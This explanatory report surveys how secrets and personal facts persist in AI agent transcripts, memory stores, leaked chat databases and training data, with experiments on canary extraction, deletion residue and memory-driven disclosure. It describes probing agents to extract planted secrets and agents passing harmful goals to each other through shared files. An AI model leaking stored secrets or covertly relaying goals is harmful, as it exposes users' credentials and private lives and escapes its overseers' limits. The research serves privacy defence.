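| Claude Code, ordinary transcript | Automatic deletion after 30 days, unless the user changes the period |
| Claude Code, memory notes for a project | The user, by hand or with a purge command |
| Claude Code, transcript last continued in Anthropic's desktop app | Automatic deletion only if the user or employer has set a limit, with an exception for some health-data customers |
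| Claude Code, diagnostic snapshot of the program's working memory | The user, by hand, since the purge command leaves it alone |
| Copilot, session files | The user, by deleting the folder |
| Copilot, local database | The user, by rebuilding the index after deleting the files |
| Copilot, uploaded copy | The user, on GitHub's website, since deleting local files has no effect on it |

A user who deletes a transcript because it contains a password may still leave the password in a memory note or an online copy. Some users want to keep their transcripts. Willison (2025), a software developer who had 379 MB of them, called the 30-day deletion a "nasty default behavior" and published a setting that delays it for 274 years. He uses the logs to show how he carried out a project, which is a good reason to keep them, but the setting also preserves any credentials they contain.

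Companies can also collect agent logs centrally. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, describes an option that sends a record of the agent's activity to a monitoring service. The option is off by default, and when a company turns it on, Codex still removes the text of users' prompts unless configured not to. But the event it sends after each tool call includes a snippet of the tool's output, which is where the password came from in the invented example.

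In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) measured how often credentials end up in Copilot session histories. They searched all 45 sessions on one Intel developer's workstation, recorded during ordinary work between April and October 2026. Strings that looked like credentials appeared in 1,326 of about 102,000 records and in 16 of the 45 sessions. The developer typed 44 of those records. The agent produced the other 1,282, either by repeating a string in its own messages or by putting it into a command.

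Some of these matches are probably false, because the search included loose patterns, such as password assignments, that also match placeholders. A narrower search for well-known token formats found 208 matches in 11 sessions, but these came from only five different tokens, or about 40 matches per token. Khan and K S did not report testing whether the tokens worked, though they say the owner must replace the affected credentials before anyone shares the data more widely. One developer's sessions can't establish a general rate, but they show that most of the copying can happen after the user has finished typing. A filter on prompts alone would have missed nearly all of it. Khan and K S also built a log of the agent's actions in the same sessions, without the text of messages and commands, and it contained no matches.

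People also publish agent transcripts online. A study from August 2026 recovered 182 credentials from 6,708 of these transcripts, including some from parts that the owners could not read.

Histories that stay on a private machine are safer, unless the machine is compromised. In the Shai-Hulud 2 attack, malicious software searched developers' computers for credentials and posted what it found to GitHub repositories. GitGuardian analyzed 6,943 of the affected machines, 59% of which were servers that build and test software automatically. The machines contained 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, an average of about nine copies per secret. Similar software could also search transcripts stored as plain text.

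### Exposed databases of conversations

The largest exposures of chat records have come from simple failures to protect a database. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports, based on a security researcher's account and emails, that Chat & Ask AI left hundreds of millions of private messages open to outsiders. The app has a claimed user base of more than 50 million. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) gives the researcher's estimate of 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. Some users had asked how to kill themselves or how to make methamphetamine.

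A safety classifier would probably have flagged messages like these, but the researcher could reach flagged and unflagged messages alike. The model providers' deletion rules would not have helped either. Chat & Ask AI is a "wrapper", which passes its users' messages to models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and keeps its own record of them. OpenAI may delete its copy after 30 days, but that does not delete the copy in the app's database. Users have little reason to suspect that the second copy exists.

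Vyro AI, the company behind the image generator ImagineArt, left a server open that contained several days of logs with users' prompts and authentication tokens, according to *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server* in Today's General Counsel. An attacker could have used the tokens to take over accounts and read the older chats stored there. A short log can therefore give access to a much longer history, at least until the company cancels the tokens.

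The server kept only a few days of logs at a time, but it may have been open for months, because search engines had indexed it long before the reports. A single visit would have exposed only those few days, but someone who returned every few days could have collected every log written from then on.

In July 2026, Google's search results displayed a large number of conversations with Claude that users had apparently thought were private, according to *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026). Anyone could find them through an ordinary search, without a break-in. Removing a page may not be enough once a search engine has indexed it, because the index can keep showing its text for a time.

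In a different kind of incident in June 2024, Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to the secrets stored for Spaces, its service for hosting applications. Developers had deliberately stored these credentials there for their applications to use. Kenney and colleagues point out that Hugging Face's disclosure does not establish that the intruder took every secret or used any of them. Hugging Face still advised users to replace their credentials, which was sensible because replacing a key is much easier than finding out whether somebody has copied it.

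### Grok Build and the uploaded repositories

In July 2026, a researcher known as cereblab examined the network traffic of Grok Build, a coding agent from xAI (also called SpaceXAI), and found that it was uploading users' entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage. In a test on a 12 GB repository whose files the model never read, the exchange with the model took about 192 KB of traffic, while a separate channel sent 5.1 GiB to storage (The Hacker News, 2026). From one intercepted upload, cereblab reconstructed the repository and recovered a file that the agent had been told not to open.

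The uploads included the full history of each repository. Git, which developers use to track changes, keeps earlier versions of every file. Even if the engineer in the invented example had removed the password Tern-4471-quay from the backup script a year ago, it would still be in the history, and Grok Build would have uploaded it.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes more of the researcher's findings. Grok Build also sent the unredacted contents of a .env file, where developers commonly keep keys and passwords. It sent them twice, once in the text given to the model and once in an archive of the session. In another test, the researcher asked the agent only to reply "OK" and to read no files, but the program still uploaded the repository. An instruction to the model could not prevent this, because the surrounding software did the uploading regardless of the model's actions.

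Individual users may have exposed much more than code. Willison (2026) relays the account of someone who ran Grok Build in their home directory and saw it upload their SSH keys (which give access to other computers), password manager database, documents and photos. The user can revoke only the keys and passwords.

xAI changed the program's behaviour soon after the findings appeared, apparently from its own servers, since the uploads stopped without an update. It said that it had kept no code from customers with zero data retention and had respected the choice of users who turned uploading off, though in the early beta data retention had been on by default. Musk promised that all the uploaded data would be "completely and utterly deleted". As Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) notes, developers may still have to replace any credentials in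 their repositories, because deletion does not undo the earlier exposure.

The uploads took place whether or not the repository contained anything suspicious, and no flags or reviewers were involved. The intercepted traffic proves that the files left the researcher's machine and that xAI's storage accepted them, but it doesn't show whether employees read them or the company trained a model on them. Axios lists other open questions, including how many people the uploads affected, how long xAI kept the data and how customers could verify its deletion. Verification is especially important because many users may not have known that xAI had their data.

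### From stored sessions to a model's output

AI developers train models on records of real work with agents. *TrajLong* (2026) describes a training set made from sessions in which agents carried out users' software development and office tasks. The researchers replace names, email addresses, payment-card numbers, personal file paths and internal domains. They also use a language model to identify sessions that involve sensitive personal information or a confidential company project, and they discard those sessions entirely.

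This procedure excludes flagged conversations from training, whereas under Anthropic's consumer terms a flag can cause a conversation to be included. If the screening model wrongly passes a session, it enters the training set with only the replacements to protect it. Discarding a session from the training set does not by itself delete the original record.

Whether a model later repeats a secret from such a session is a separate question, and Leon's article describes an effect that is easily confused with it. He suggests that models recommend writing keys directly into programs partly because they have seen millions of examples of it. A model that does this has learned an insecure practice, but the key it writes may be made up and not work. Repeating a particular person's working key would be memorization, which the scan of Common Crawl did not test for.

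An investigator tracing a leak from a flagged transcript to a model's output would have to show that the transcript contained the secret, that a developer trained a model on it, and that the model then produced the secret without having it in its context. They would also have to rule out other sources, which would be hopeless for a key that appears on thousands of web pages. Normally only the provider has the records needed to show the first two, and a user who sees a familiar password in an answer can't tell which text it came from. None of the incidents described here includes this evidence. In an experiment, researchers can rule out other sources by using canaries, which appear only where the researchers put them.

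## Experiments on secrets in agent memory

Researchers can test agent memory more directly than they can test a provider's logs, because they build the whole system themselves. They put a secret into one conversation and question the agent in a later one. The results depend heavily on how the memory works.

### From one session to the next

When a session ends, the software writes part of it to a store. Some systems save the user's messages word for word. Others save a language model's summary of the session, sometimes alongside the original. Depending on its instructions, the model might summarise the engineer's session from the invented example as "Backup job fails at login, password Tern-4471-quay exposed in log" or as "Engineer is repairing the nightly backup". The software then computes an embedding of each saved passage and stores it beside the text.

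In a later session, the software embeds the user's new question and compares the result, q, with the embedding m of each saved passage. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖),

which is close to 1 when two passages have similar meanings and close to 0 when they have little in common. The software retrieves the k passages with the highest scores and puts them in the model's context, and the model then writes its response.

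Suppose the store holds three notes, and the engineer asks why last night's backup was slow. The note about the backup might score 0.74, one about disk space 0.41 and one about a holiday 0.08. If k is 1, the model receives only the backup note, which contains the password. If k is 3, it receives all three notes whatever the engineer asks, so the password is in the context even for a question about the holiday.

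The software can therefore omit a secret when it summarises the session or retrieves passages, and the model can omit it when it responds. The response becomes part of the new session, which the software will then summarise.

### Planted secrets in raw and summarised memory

Chen and colleagues measured how much the choice of stored text matters. They used 500 chat histories from LongMemEval, a benchmark whose questions require remembering earlier sessions. They planted three canaries in each history, random strings such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, and described each as a private session token. About 5.6 billion such strings are possible, so an agent that produces the right one has almost certainly read it from memory.

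The researchers stored the histories in three ways: as the user's original messages, as a list of key personal facts, or as one sentence per session. They then played the part of someone who can talk to the agent but can't open its store. They asked for the secret directly, asked what the agent remembered about the user, or imitated a developer's debugging request. For each kind of question ℓ, the extraction rate is

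AER_ℓ = (1/|C|) Σ 1[c ∈ r_ℓ(c)],

where C is the set of canaries, the sum runs over every canary c in it, and r_ℓ(c) is the agent's answer. The bracket equals 1 if the answer contains the canary exactly and 0 otherwise. If 29 of 100 canaries appear in the answers, the rate is 0.29.

In the rates below, a canary counts as recovered if any of the three kinds of question produced it. Useful recall is the share of the benchmark's own questions that the agent answered correctly. Both measures are averaged across tests with one, three and six retrieved passages.

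| Model | Stored text | Useful recall | Extraction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Original messages | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Key facts | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | One sentence per session | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Original messages | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Key facts | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | One sentence per session | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (100 histories) | Original messages | 0.63 | 0.68 |
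| Llama 3.1 8B (100 histories) | Key facts | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (100 histories) | One sentence per session | 0.48 | 0.08 |

On Gemma and GPT-4o-mini, storing key facts cut extraction by about 60% and lowered useful recall by about five points. The actual loss of recall may be smaller, because a stricter score that checked individual facts fell by no more than two points. Shortening the notes further to one sentence almost eliminated extraction on GPT-4o-mini but hardly reduced it on Gemma.

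When memory held original messages, retrieving more passages helped both the user and the questioner. On Gemma, raising the number of retrieved passages from 1 to 6 increased useful recall from 0.46 to 0.66 and extraction from 0.47 to 0.90. When memory held key facts, the number retrieved made almost no difference on these histories, because retrieval can't recover a string that the summariser has dropped. But on a second benchmark, with 19 to 32 sessions per history, extraction from key facts rose from 0.20 to 0.34 as the agent retrieved more of them.

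GPT-4o-mini's own refusals gave uneven protection. The model never revealed a canary in response to the imitation debugging request, but in a comparison on 100 histories, it revealed 66% of the canaries in its original messages when the researchers simply asked for them.

The experiment's main weakness is that its secret was a random string unrelated to the rest of the conversation, which is easy for a summariser to leave out. When Chen and colleagues separated exact strings from facts that can be paraphrased, Gemma's recall of exact strings fell from 0.40 with original messages to 0.32 with one-sentence summaries, while its recall of the other facts stayed at about 0.44. A diagnosis can be paraphrased, and a summariser told to keep key personal facts would probably keep it. The measured benefit therefore applies mostly to secrets like API keys, which their owners can revoke anyway.

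Even a password may survive if the session was about it. The canaries were incidental, whereas the agent specifically warned the engineer about Tern-4471-quay. The scoring also counted only exact copies, so an answer that described a secret or gave most of it would not have counted. The three models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may summarise and refuse differently.

### Deletion that misses derived copies

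In the deletion test mentioned earlier, the same team removed the canary by several methods, repeated their questions, and traced each recovered canary to either the original messages or the summaries. The forgetting residue of a tier t (the originals or the summaries) is the average extraction rate from that tier after deletion:

FRS_t = E[AER_t(M′, c)],

where M′ is the memory after the deletion of canary c. The researchers reported the higher of the two tiers' residues, since a single surviving copy is enough to reveal the secret. The results for Gemma were as follows.

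| What the system deleted | Residue, original messages stored | Residue, key facts stored |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| The canary in the original only | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| The canary in the original, followed by a new summary of the cleaned text | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The canary in every tier | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The canary in every tier, with a marker in its place | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When key facts were stored and only the original was deleted, GPT-4o-mini left a residue of 0.22, almost the same as Gemma. Summaries therefore make a secret harder to extract but also harder to erase, since deleting one record was enough only in the system that kept original messages.

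The residue of 0.21 comes from only 50 histories, and its 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 0.26. The zeros are less informative than they look, because once the software has removed every copy of a random string, a model can produce it only by guessing, with odds of one in billions. The string was also easy to find in the summaries because the researchers knew exactly what to search for. A real user might want to delete a diagnosis that a summary expresses as "prefers appointments away from treatment days". Chen and colleagues did not test for rewordings like this, or for traces in embeddings and caches.

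A system can find reworded copies without searching for words if it records where each memory came from. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called LinEra that does this. Whenever a model writes a memory, LinEra records every source available to the model at the time. Deleting a source makes all the memories derived from it unreadable, even to someone who later steals the store and its current keys, provided the system's cryptographic assumptions hold.

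This thoroughness can also remove useful memories. In a test on ten long conversations, forgetting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model had summarised whole sessions. Answers to questions about the conversations scored 27.8 before the deletion and 13.8 after, on a 0-to-100 scale of overlap with the correct answer. When the model had summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion erased only 3.8% of the memories, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. A summary of a whole session combines a password with everything else the user said in it, so a designer who expects deletion requests has a good reason to keep summaries short and narrow.

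Lin and colleagues also list copies outside the memory store. A running agent may already have copied the secret into its working summary or task plan, and deleting the stored note doesn't remove those copies. Backups can also hold the secret. If an operator restores last week's snapshot, a password that a user deleted yesterday comes back unless the system applies the later deletions to the restored copy.

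A deletion test should therefore state which copies it covers and how the tester can reach them. The survey suggests a requirement of the form

Pr[a probe exposes the deleted secret] ≤ ε,

for a named set of stores, a named set of probes and a limit ε chosen before the test. The probes matter because an agent's ordinary search may fail to find a surviving note that a thief with a copy of the files could simply read. Few researchers work on this part of the problem. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on persistent agents and found that they concentrate on accumulating and retrieving stored information much more than on governing, recovering or deleting it.

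### How an agent's replies draw out private facts

In the canary experiment, the secret was in memory from the start, but an agent with memory can also cause its user to reveal more. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) studied this in simulated conversations. They built 300 user profiles from US census records, each with 24 attributes such as age, income, disability and citizenship. A language model played each user in 80 sessions of ordinary requests to a support agent, and the agent's model summarised each session.

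In one setting, the agent could read the earlier summaries during the conversation. In the other, it could not, although the software still wrote and kept them. After every fifth session, a model read the full set of summaries and guessed all 24 attributes. Leakage after s sessions is the weighted share of correct guesses:

Leak(s) = (1/N) Σ_p Σ_a w_a · 1[ŷ_{p,s,a} = y_{p,a}],

where N is the number of profiles, y is the true value of attribute a for person p, and ŷ is the guess. The weights w_a add up to 1 and give less weight to attributes that overlap, such as personal and household income. Because both settings produced the same kind of record, any difference in leakage came from the conversations themselves.

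Leakage after 80 sessions averaged 59.3% with memory and 53.3% without, and all four support models showed a gap of five to eight points. When a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the same summaries, the averages were 66.3% and 58.5%. In the early sessions, memory sometimes reduced leakage, since users had less to explain and wrote fewer words.

The later gap came from a loop in which the agent brought up remembered details and users responded by revealing more. In one simulated case, a user mentions changing shifts at work, and the summary records it. Some sessions later, the agent gives advice that assumes the user works shifts. The user agrees and adds a detail, which goes into the next summary. Kaneko and colleagues found that 38% of the responses with memory brought up a value from an earlier session. Users confirmed 28% of these values, corrected 5% and left nearly all the rest unchallenged.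 The first message of a session revealed about as much in both settings, and the difference appeared only after the agent had replied.

To test whether mentioning an attribute leads to more mentions of it, the researchers removed every mention of certain attributes from the agent's replies for ten sessions. This prevented 21 first disclosures per 1,000 attributes, compared with about 9 expected if each mention affected only the user's next message. So a mention also made later mentions more likely, and those led to further disclosures.

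Every way of responding to a wrong value had a drawback for users. Correcting it reveals the right one. Leaving it alone lets it enter the record, which happened to 65% of the wrong values that users neither corrected nor refused to discuss. Refusing to discuss the subject can also reveal information. In runs where a filter stopped users from stating their attributes, users without health insurance declined to discuss insurance three times as often as insured users (21% against 7%). After a refusal, the guesses were correct for 41% of the uninsured users, up from 27%, but for only 71% of the insured, down from 90%. Refusing therefore tended to make users look uninsured whether or not they were. However, the simulated users chose when to refuse, and real people may refuse to discuss different subjects.

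The researchers then compared several protections on two of the models. They scored the replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and coherence, using model ratings checked by humans. Coherence meant how well a reply carried on from earlier sessions.

| Setting | Leakage | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory without protection | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Filter that rejects messages stating an attribute | 53% | 3.7 | 3.9 |
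| Filter that also rejects hints | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Anonymising the user's messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Anonymising summaries before storage | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Instruction to the agent | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |

The instruction forbade the agent to state, assume or ask about the user's attributes unless the user raised them. It worked because it broke the loop at the agent's reply. Some of the filters and anonymisers reduced leakage further, but the instruction kept most of the improvement in reply quality that memory provides. The stricter filter reduced leakage the most, but its replies were no better than those of an agent without memory. It also needed the user's true profile to recognise hints, which a real filter wouldn't have.

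Even with the instruction, the summaries revealed 53% of the attributes, the same as without memory. The instruction prevents the extra disclosures that the agent provokes, but not those that the user volunteers, such as a diagnosis in the first message. It also doesn't change the stored summaries, so anyone who steals them can read them. The experiment covered personal attributes, not credentials, and a password is much less likely to come up in small talk.

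A small trial suggests that the loop also occurs outside simulation. Eight people held 30 sessions each about matters in their own lives, with memory switched on and off in blocks of five sessions. The researchers asked them not to state any of eight attributes. For all eight people, the agent's model correctly guessed more attributes for the first time with memory on than with it off. By the end, it had three to six of each person's eight attributes right. For seven people, it correctly guessed at least one attribute that they could not remember stating. The trial is too small to show how large the effect is.

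The design of the memory also affected leakage. In a further simulation, leakage rose by three to six points when the agent retrieved only the five most relevant summaries, compared with eight to eleven when it read them all. Mem0, a system that updates and deletes individual facts as it goes, still added ten points when the agent read everything that remained.

### Secrets that no single record contains

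A filter can recognise a password or a stated diagnosis, but some secrets exist only in the connection between harmless records. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to note the date of an appointment. In another session, the user mentions the programme code used to book it. In a third, the user comes across a public directory entry showing that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. None of these sessions reveals much alone, but together they show that the user will attend counselling at that clinic on that date. When the user later asks for a packing list, the agent might mention the counselling even though the list doesn't require it.

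The researchers built 288 invented cases of this kind in a benchmark called MemJoin. Three language models checked each case. All three had to find that no single session revealed the secret, and at least two had to recover it from the full history. Six memory systems then processed the sessions in order, and the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, used what each system retrieved to carry out an ordinary task. The researchers ran every case three times and counted it as disclosed if at least two answers linked the user to the service, the place and the date. The disclosure rate is the share of cases counted as disclosed.

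| What the model received | All three details reached the model | Disclosed, with retrieved records | Disclosed, with the whole store |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 100.0% | 13.9% | 14.9% |
| MemGPT | 100.0% | 11.1% | 14.2% |
| Mem0 | 64.8% | 9.4% | 14.6% |
| SimpleMem | 81.5% | 9.4% | 17.7% |
| MemoryBank | 98.4% | 8.7% | 13.9% |
| LangMem | 60.2% | 5.9% | 6.6% |
| Full history, no memory system | 100.0% | 22.9% | Does not apply |
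| The task alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | Does not apply |

The model disclosed secrets less often with every memory system than with the full history, partly because the systems had lost or failed to retrieve some of the details. LangMem had the lowest rate, but all three details reached the model in only 60.2% of its runs. In those runs, 13.8% of the answers disclosed the secret, close to A-Mem's 14.4%, so LangMem's low rate is due more to missing details than to the model withholding the secret. Memory systems can also lead the model to disclose secrets that it would not disclose with the full history. Of the 40 cases in which the model disclosed the secret with A-Mem, 15 were not disclosed when it read the full history, perhaps because A-Mem links related notes.

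A scanner that examines one record at a time will miss secrets like these because no single record reveals them. When the software saves the appointment date, the directory entry that gives it meaning may not have arrived yet. Checking every combination of records soon becomes impractical, since a store of 80 records contains 3,160 pairs and about 1.6 million groups of four. But the agents in this experiment retrieved at most five records at a time, so it is much easier to check those records together or to check the answer.

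Yang and colleagues confirmed that the connections between records mattered by removing the names and reference codes that linked them. They compared 207 cases in which the service, place and date all remained visible before and after the change. Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem, from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT, and from 25.6% to 8.7% when the original sessions were supplied one by one. A scanner that looks for sensitive values would have found the same values before and after the change, even though disclosure fell by more than half in every setup.

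Masking personal values eliminated disclosure with A-Mem, but the share of tasks completed fell from 20.2% to 5.2%. Supplying only the best-matching record also eliminated disclosure, but completion fell from 20.1% to 13.2%. A separate model that checked each finished answer removed all disclosures with A-Mem, and completion rose to 27.8%. However, the checker had been given information about what each task permitted, which a real system might not have, and the rise came mainly from tasks that gave credit for leaving out unrelated personal details.

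In MemJoin, a stronger privacy instruction reduced disclosure from 11.1% to 5.9% with MemGPT but only from 13.9% to 13.2% with A-Mem, and the A-Mem change could easily be chance. Two differences may explain why an instruction was more successful in the simulated conversations. Kaneko and colleagues' instruction named the kinds of attribute the agent should avoid, whereas MemJoin's gave general guidance and a warning about combining records. The MemJoin agents also already had a short instruction not to volunteer private facts, which left less room for improvement. An instruction probably works best when the agent can recognise the facts it covers, and in MemJoin nobody had stated the sensitive fact.

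The benchmark's exact rates are not reliable estimates for real products, because the cases are invented and language models graded the answers without a systematic check by people. With other models doing the tasks, disclosure from retrieved records ranged from 0.7% to 20.1%. Task completion was low throughout, so these agents were not very capable assistants. Still, every memory system disclosed secrets in some cases with every model tested.

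### Memory shared between users and agents

The agents discussed so far each served one user, and the danger was that they would disclose a secret to the wrong recipient. When several people share a memory store, one user can learn another's secret by asking the agent a question. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes a hypothetical research group whose agent keeps a shared notebook of useful methods. One scientist runs crystallography experiments, and the agent saves the preferred settings. When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent summarises the notebook and reveals the scientist's unpublished project. The agent saved whatever made the work go better, so it had no reason to treat the settings as secret.

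The best experimental evidence comes from MemLeak, a study by Mudgal and colleagues that Lin and colleagues summarise. MemLeak traced leaks between users to agents that searched everyone's memories together, so one user's question could retrieve another user's note. Three fixes each blocked these leaks: giving each user a separate store, searching only the notes that belong to the user, and checking ownership after retrieval. The users were synthetic, so the study doesn't show how often products have this fault.

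The rule behind these remedies is that the system may retrieve a note for a user only if that user is allowed to see it. A program can enforce this rule by checking a label on each note, without relying on a model's judgement about what is private. The engineer's password would then stay out of a colleague's context even if the colleague's question perfectly matched the note containing it.

Labels are harder to apply to summaries. If a program condenses five colleagues' notes into one account of the week's work, the summary may contain a secret from any of them. The survey therefore calls for a separate check on derived summaries, based on who may see each contributing note. The strictest version would release the summary only to people who may see all the notes, which could make it useless to most of the group. A less strict version would need a filter that can remove one person's secrets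 from the text.

Permissions also change. A collaborator who leaves a project should no longer receive its restricted settings, but the agent may still hold a handover note that quotes them, or an old record that says the collaborator has access. Lin and colleagues propose testing agents on the same history with access kept, withdrawn, and withdrawn then restored. The last case would also catch agents that keep refusing someone whose access has been restored.

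Ownership labels can't help when two people use one account, since the system treats them as a single user. They also don't cover information that agents pass to one another outside the memory store. In an experiment also described in the survey, Das and colleagues gave agents harmful goals and then switched off their memory. Some of the agents passed the goals on through shared files. Those agents had been set up to misbehave, but an ordinary agent could also leave a password in a shared file, and a limit on the memory store alone would not stop another agent from reading it.

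### Limits on what memory stores and for how long

The safest time to remove a secret is before the software writes it to memory. Lin and colleagues' system, MemPrivacy, replaces sensitive passages with labelled placeholders on the user's device. The provider's model might receive "the password is PASSWORD_1", and only the device keeps the list that connects the placeholder to the real password, Tern-4471-quay. The agent can still follow the conversation, and a stolen copy of the provider's store would not contain the password. MemPrivacy can only replace passages it recognises as sensitive, so it would not catch the harmless-looking records in MemJoin.

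Commercial products mostly leave it to users to delete secrets from memory. Claude Code's project notes and ChatGPT's saved memories can outlast the conversations they came from, unless the user finds and deletes them too.

Developers who build their own agents can decide what goes into memory, but they may not check the default settings closely. Kaneko and colleagues point out that Mem0's default instructions for extracting facts do not exclude the agent's own assumptions about the user. A wrong guess by the agent can therefore enter memory as a fact. An explicit rule helps only partly. Their summariser was told to record only what the user had said, but it still recorded some of the agent's guesses that the user had not challenged.

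Some memory systems discard notes that the agent has not used for a while. This saves space, but it is a poor way to limit how long a secret is kept, because useful notes are often sensitive. An agent that reads a note containing a backup password every morning would keep the password indefinitely, yet might discard a harmless note about the office printer. A fixed expiry date is more predictable. A confidential forecast could expire on the day it is published, and a note containing a credential could expire as soon as the task is finished.

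If each note has its own expiry date, an agent can keep information past that date by repeating it. Suppose notes last 30 days, and an agent records a user's diagnosis on day 1. On day 25 the agent mentions the diagnosis in a reply, the user confirms it, and the software writes a new note. The original expires on day 31, but the new one lasts until day 55, and another mention before then would extend the storage period again. To enforce the limit, the system would have to record that the second note repeats the first and give it the same expiry date.

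## What theory says about a secret in training data

An expiry date can't remove a secret from a model's weights, so a team that wants to train on flagged conversations needs to know beforehand how much of a secret the model could store. Theory provides a measure of how well a model has stored a particular secret, and a training method that limits what it can store. But the limit weakens quickly when the secret appears in several records, as secrets in flagged conversations often do.

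### Why training stores a random string

Training lowers the sum of −log p over all tokens (short pieces of text), measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Suppose a record ends with the invented words "the door code is 738204". A model that has learned to predict six digits here, but hasn't learned this code, gives each digit a probability of 1/10. This adds 3.3 bits per digit to the sum, or 19.9 bits for the code. Because the digits are random, learning more about grammar or the world can't reduce that amount. Training can reduce it only by making these six digits more likely after these words. Storing the code therefore lowers the sum, even though it doesn't help the model predict other text.

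In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one made-up sentence containing a social security number to 5 MB of financial news and trained a small model on the result. The model completed the number when given its first few digits. The researchers had stopped training before the model began to overfit, that is, to improve on its training text while getting worse on new text. In a related run, memorization of a planted number rose while the model was still improving on new text and peaked when that improvement ended. Stopping early therefore doesn't prevent memorization, and weight decay and dropout, two standard remedies for overfitting, didn't either. The model was of an older type than today's language models, but it learned by lowering the same kind of sum.

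### Exposure

A low cost in bits doesn't prove that a model has memorized a text, since a common phrase is cheap to predict anyway. Carlini and colleagues therefore compare the secret with every other secret of the same form. They rank all the possibilities by how likely the model finds them, with the likeliest at rank 1, and define

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret).

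A six-digit code has 1,000,000 possible values. If the true code has rank 1, its exposure is log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits. At rank 1,000, its exposure is 19.9 − 10.0, or about 10 bits. A code that the model has never seen could have any rank, so its exposure is typically about 1 bit.

Someone without the model would need about half a million guesses on average to find the code, but someone who can use the model to rank the codes by likelihood needs only 1,000 if the true code ranks 1,000th. A thousand guesses would easily open a stolen file that allows unlimited attempts, but not a door that locks after five wrong ones.

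A secret that ranks first among the candidates may still not appear when someone prompts the model. In one test, the planted number, 281265017, ranked first among a billion candidates, but the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, so picking the most likely digit at each step would have failed at the first digit. A search that compared whole numbers found a planted number of this kind with about 100,000 queries to the model.

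*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which uses exposure to test fine-tuned models, notes that the values depend on the set of candidates. If a tester varies only the digits in the invented password Tern-4471-quay, there are 10,000 candidates and the highest possible exposure is 13.3 bits. If the tester also varies the words, using 200 birds and 50 waterfront words, there are 100 million candidates and the highest is 26.6 bits. The same model could reach the maximum on both scales, so an exposure figure means little without the size of the set. A diagnosis has no obvious set of candidates, and some diagnoses are likelier than others before any training.

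### Differential privacy and the guessing bound

Exposure describes one secret in a model that already exists. Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, and it limits in advance what any one record can reveal. A procedure has this property if it would produce almost the same range of models, with almost the same probabilities, whether or not the record was in the data. Formally, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let M be the training procedure, which involves some randomness. For every set S of possible results,

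Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the e^ε limit fails. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, describes ε below 10 as reasonable and below 1 as strong.

The usual method changes each training step. The program computes a separate gradient for each record, which determines how that record would change the weights. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, adds the gradients together, and then adds random noise in proportion to C. Since no record can move the total by more than C, the noise makes it hard to tell whether a given record was included. The program also tracks the total privacy loss across all steps, so the final ε covers a record that training uses many times.

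A limit on guessing follows directly. Suppose one record contains a code drawn at random from N equally likely values, and nothing else in the data reveals it. An attacker examines the finished model and names one code. If training had left that record out, the model would contain no information about the code, and the guess would be right with probability 1/N. The models that would lead the attacker to the right code form one of the sets S in the definition, so with the record included

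Pr[correct guess] ≤ e^ε/N + δ.

With ε = 2 and N = 1,000,000, and ignoring δ, the bound is 7.4 in a million, compared with 1 in a million for a blind guess. It holds even if the attacker has the model's weights and unlimited computing power.

### What copies do to the bound

If the code is in k records, removing it from the data means removing k records, and each removal can change the probability by another factor of e^ε. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) states the general rule, known as group privacy, which here gives

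Pr[correct guess] ≤ e^(kε)/N + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The table shows the first term for a six-digit code with ε = 2.

| Records containing the code | Highest possible chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 6 | 16% |
| 7 | No limit (the formula gives 120%) |

A flag can easily produce this many records. If a team trains on a transcript, its memory summary, its review ticket and an exported classifier example, the code is in four records. A long transcript can also count as several records, because many training programs cut text into fixed-length pieces. The password might then appear in one piece as tool output and in another as part of the agent's report. The guarantee still holds for each record, but it no longer ensures useful protection for the password.

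A longer secret helps only by reducing the first term, because the second term doesn't depend on N. A random 128-bit key has so many possible values that the first term is negligible for dozens of copies. But with ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the second term reaches 46% at twelve copies and passes 100% at thirteen.

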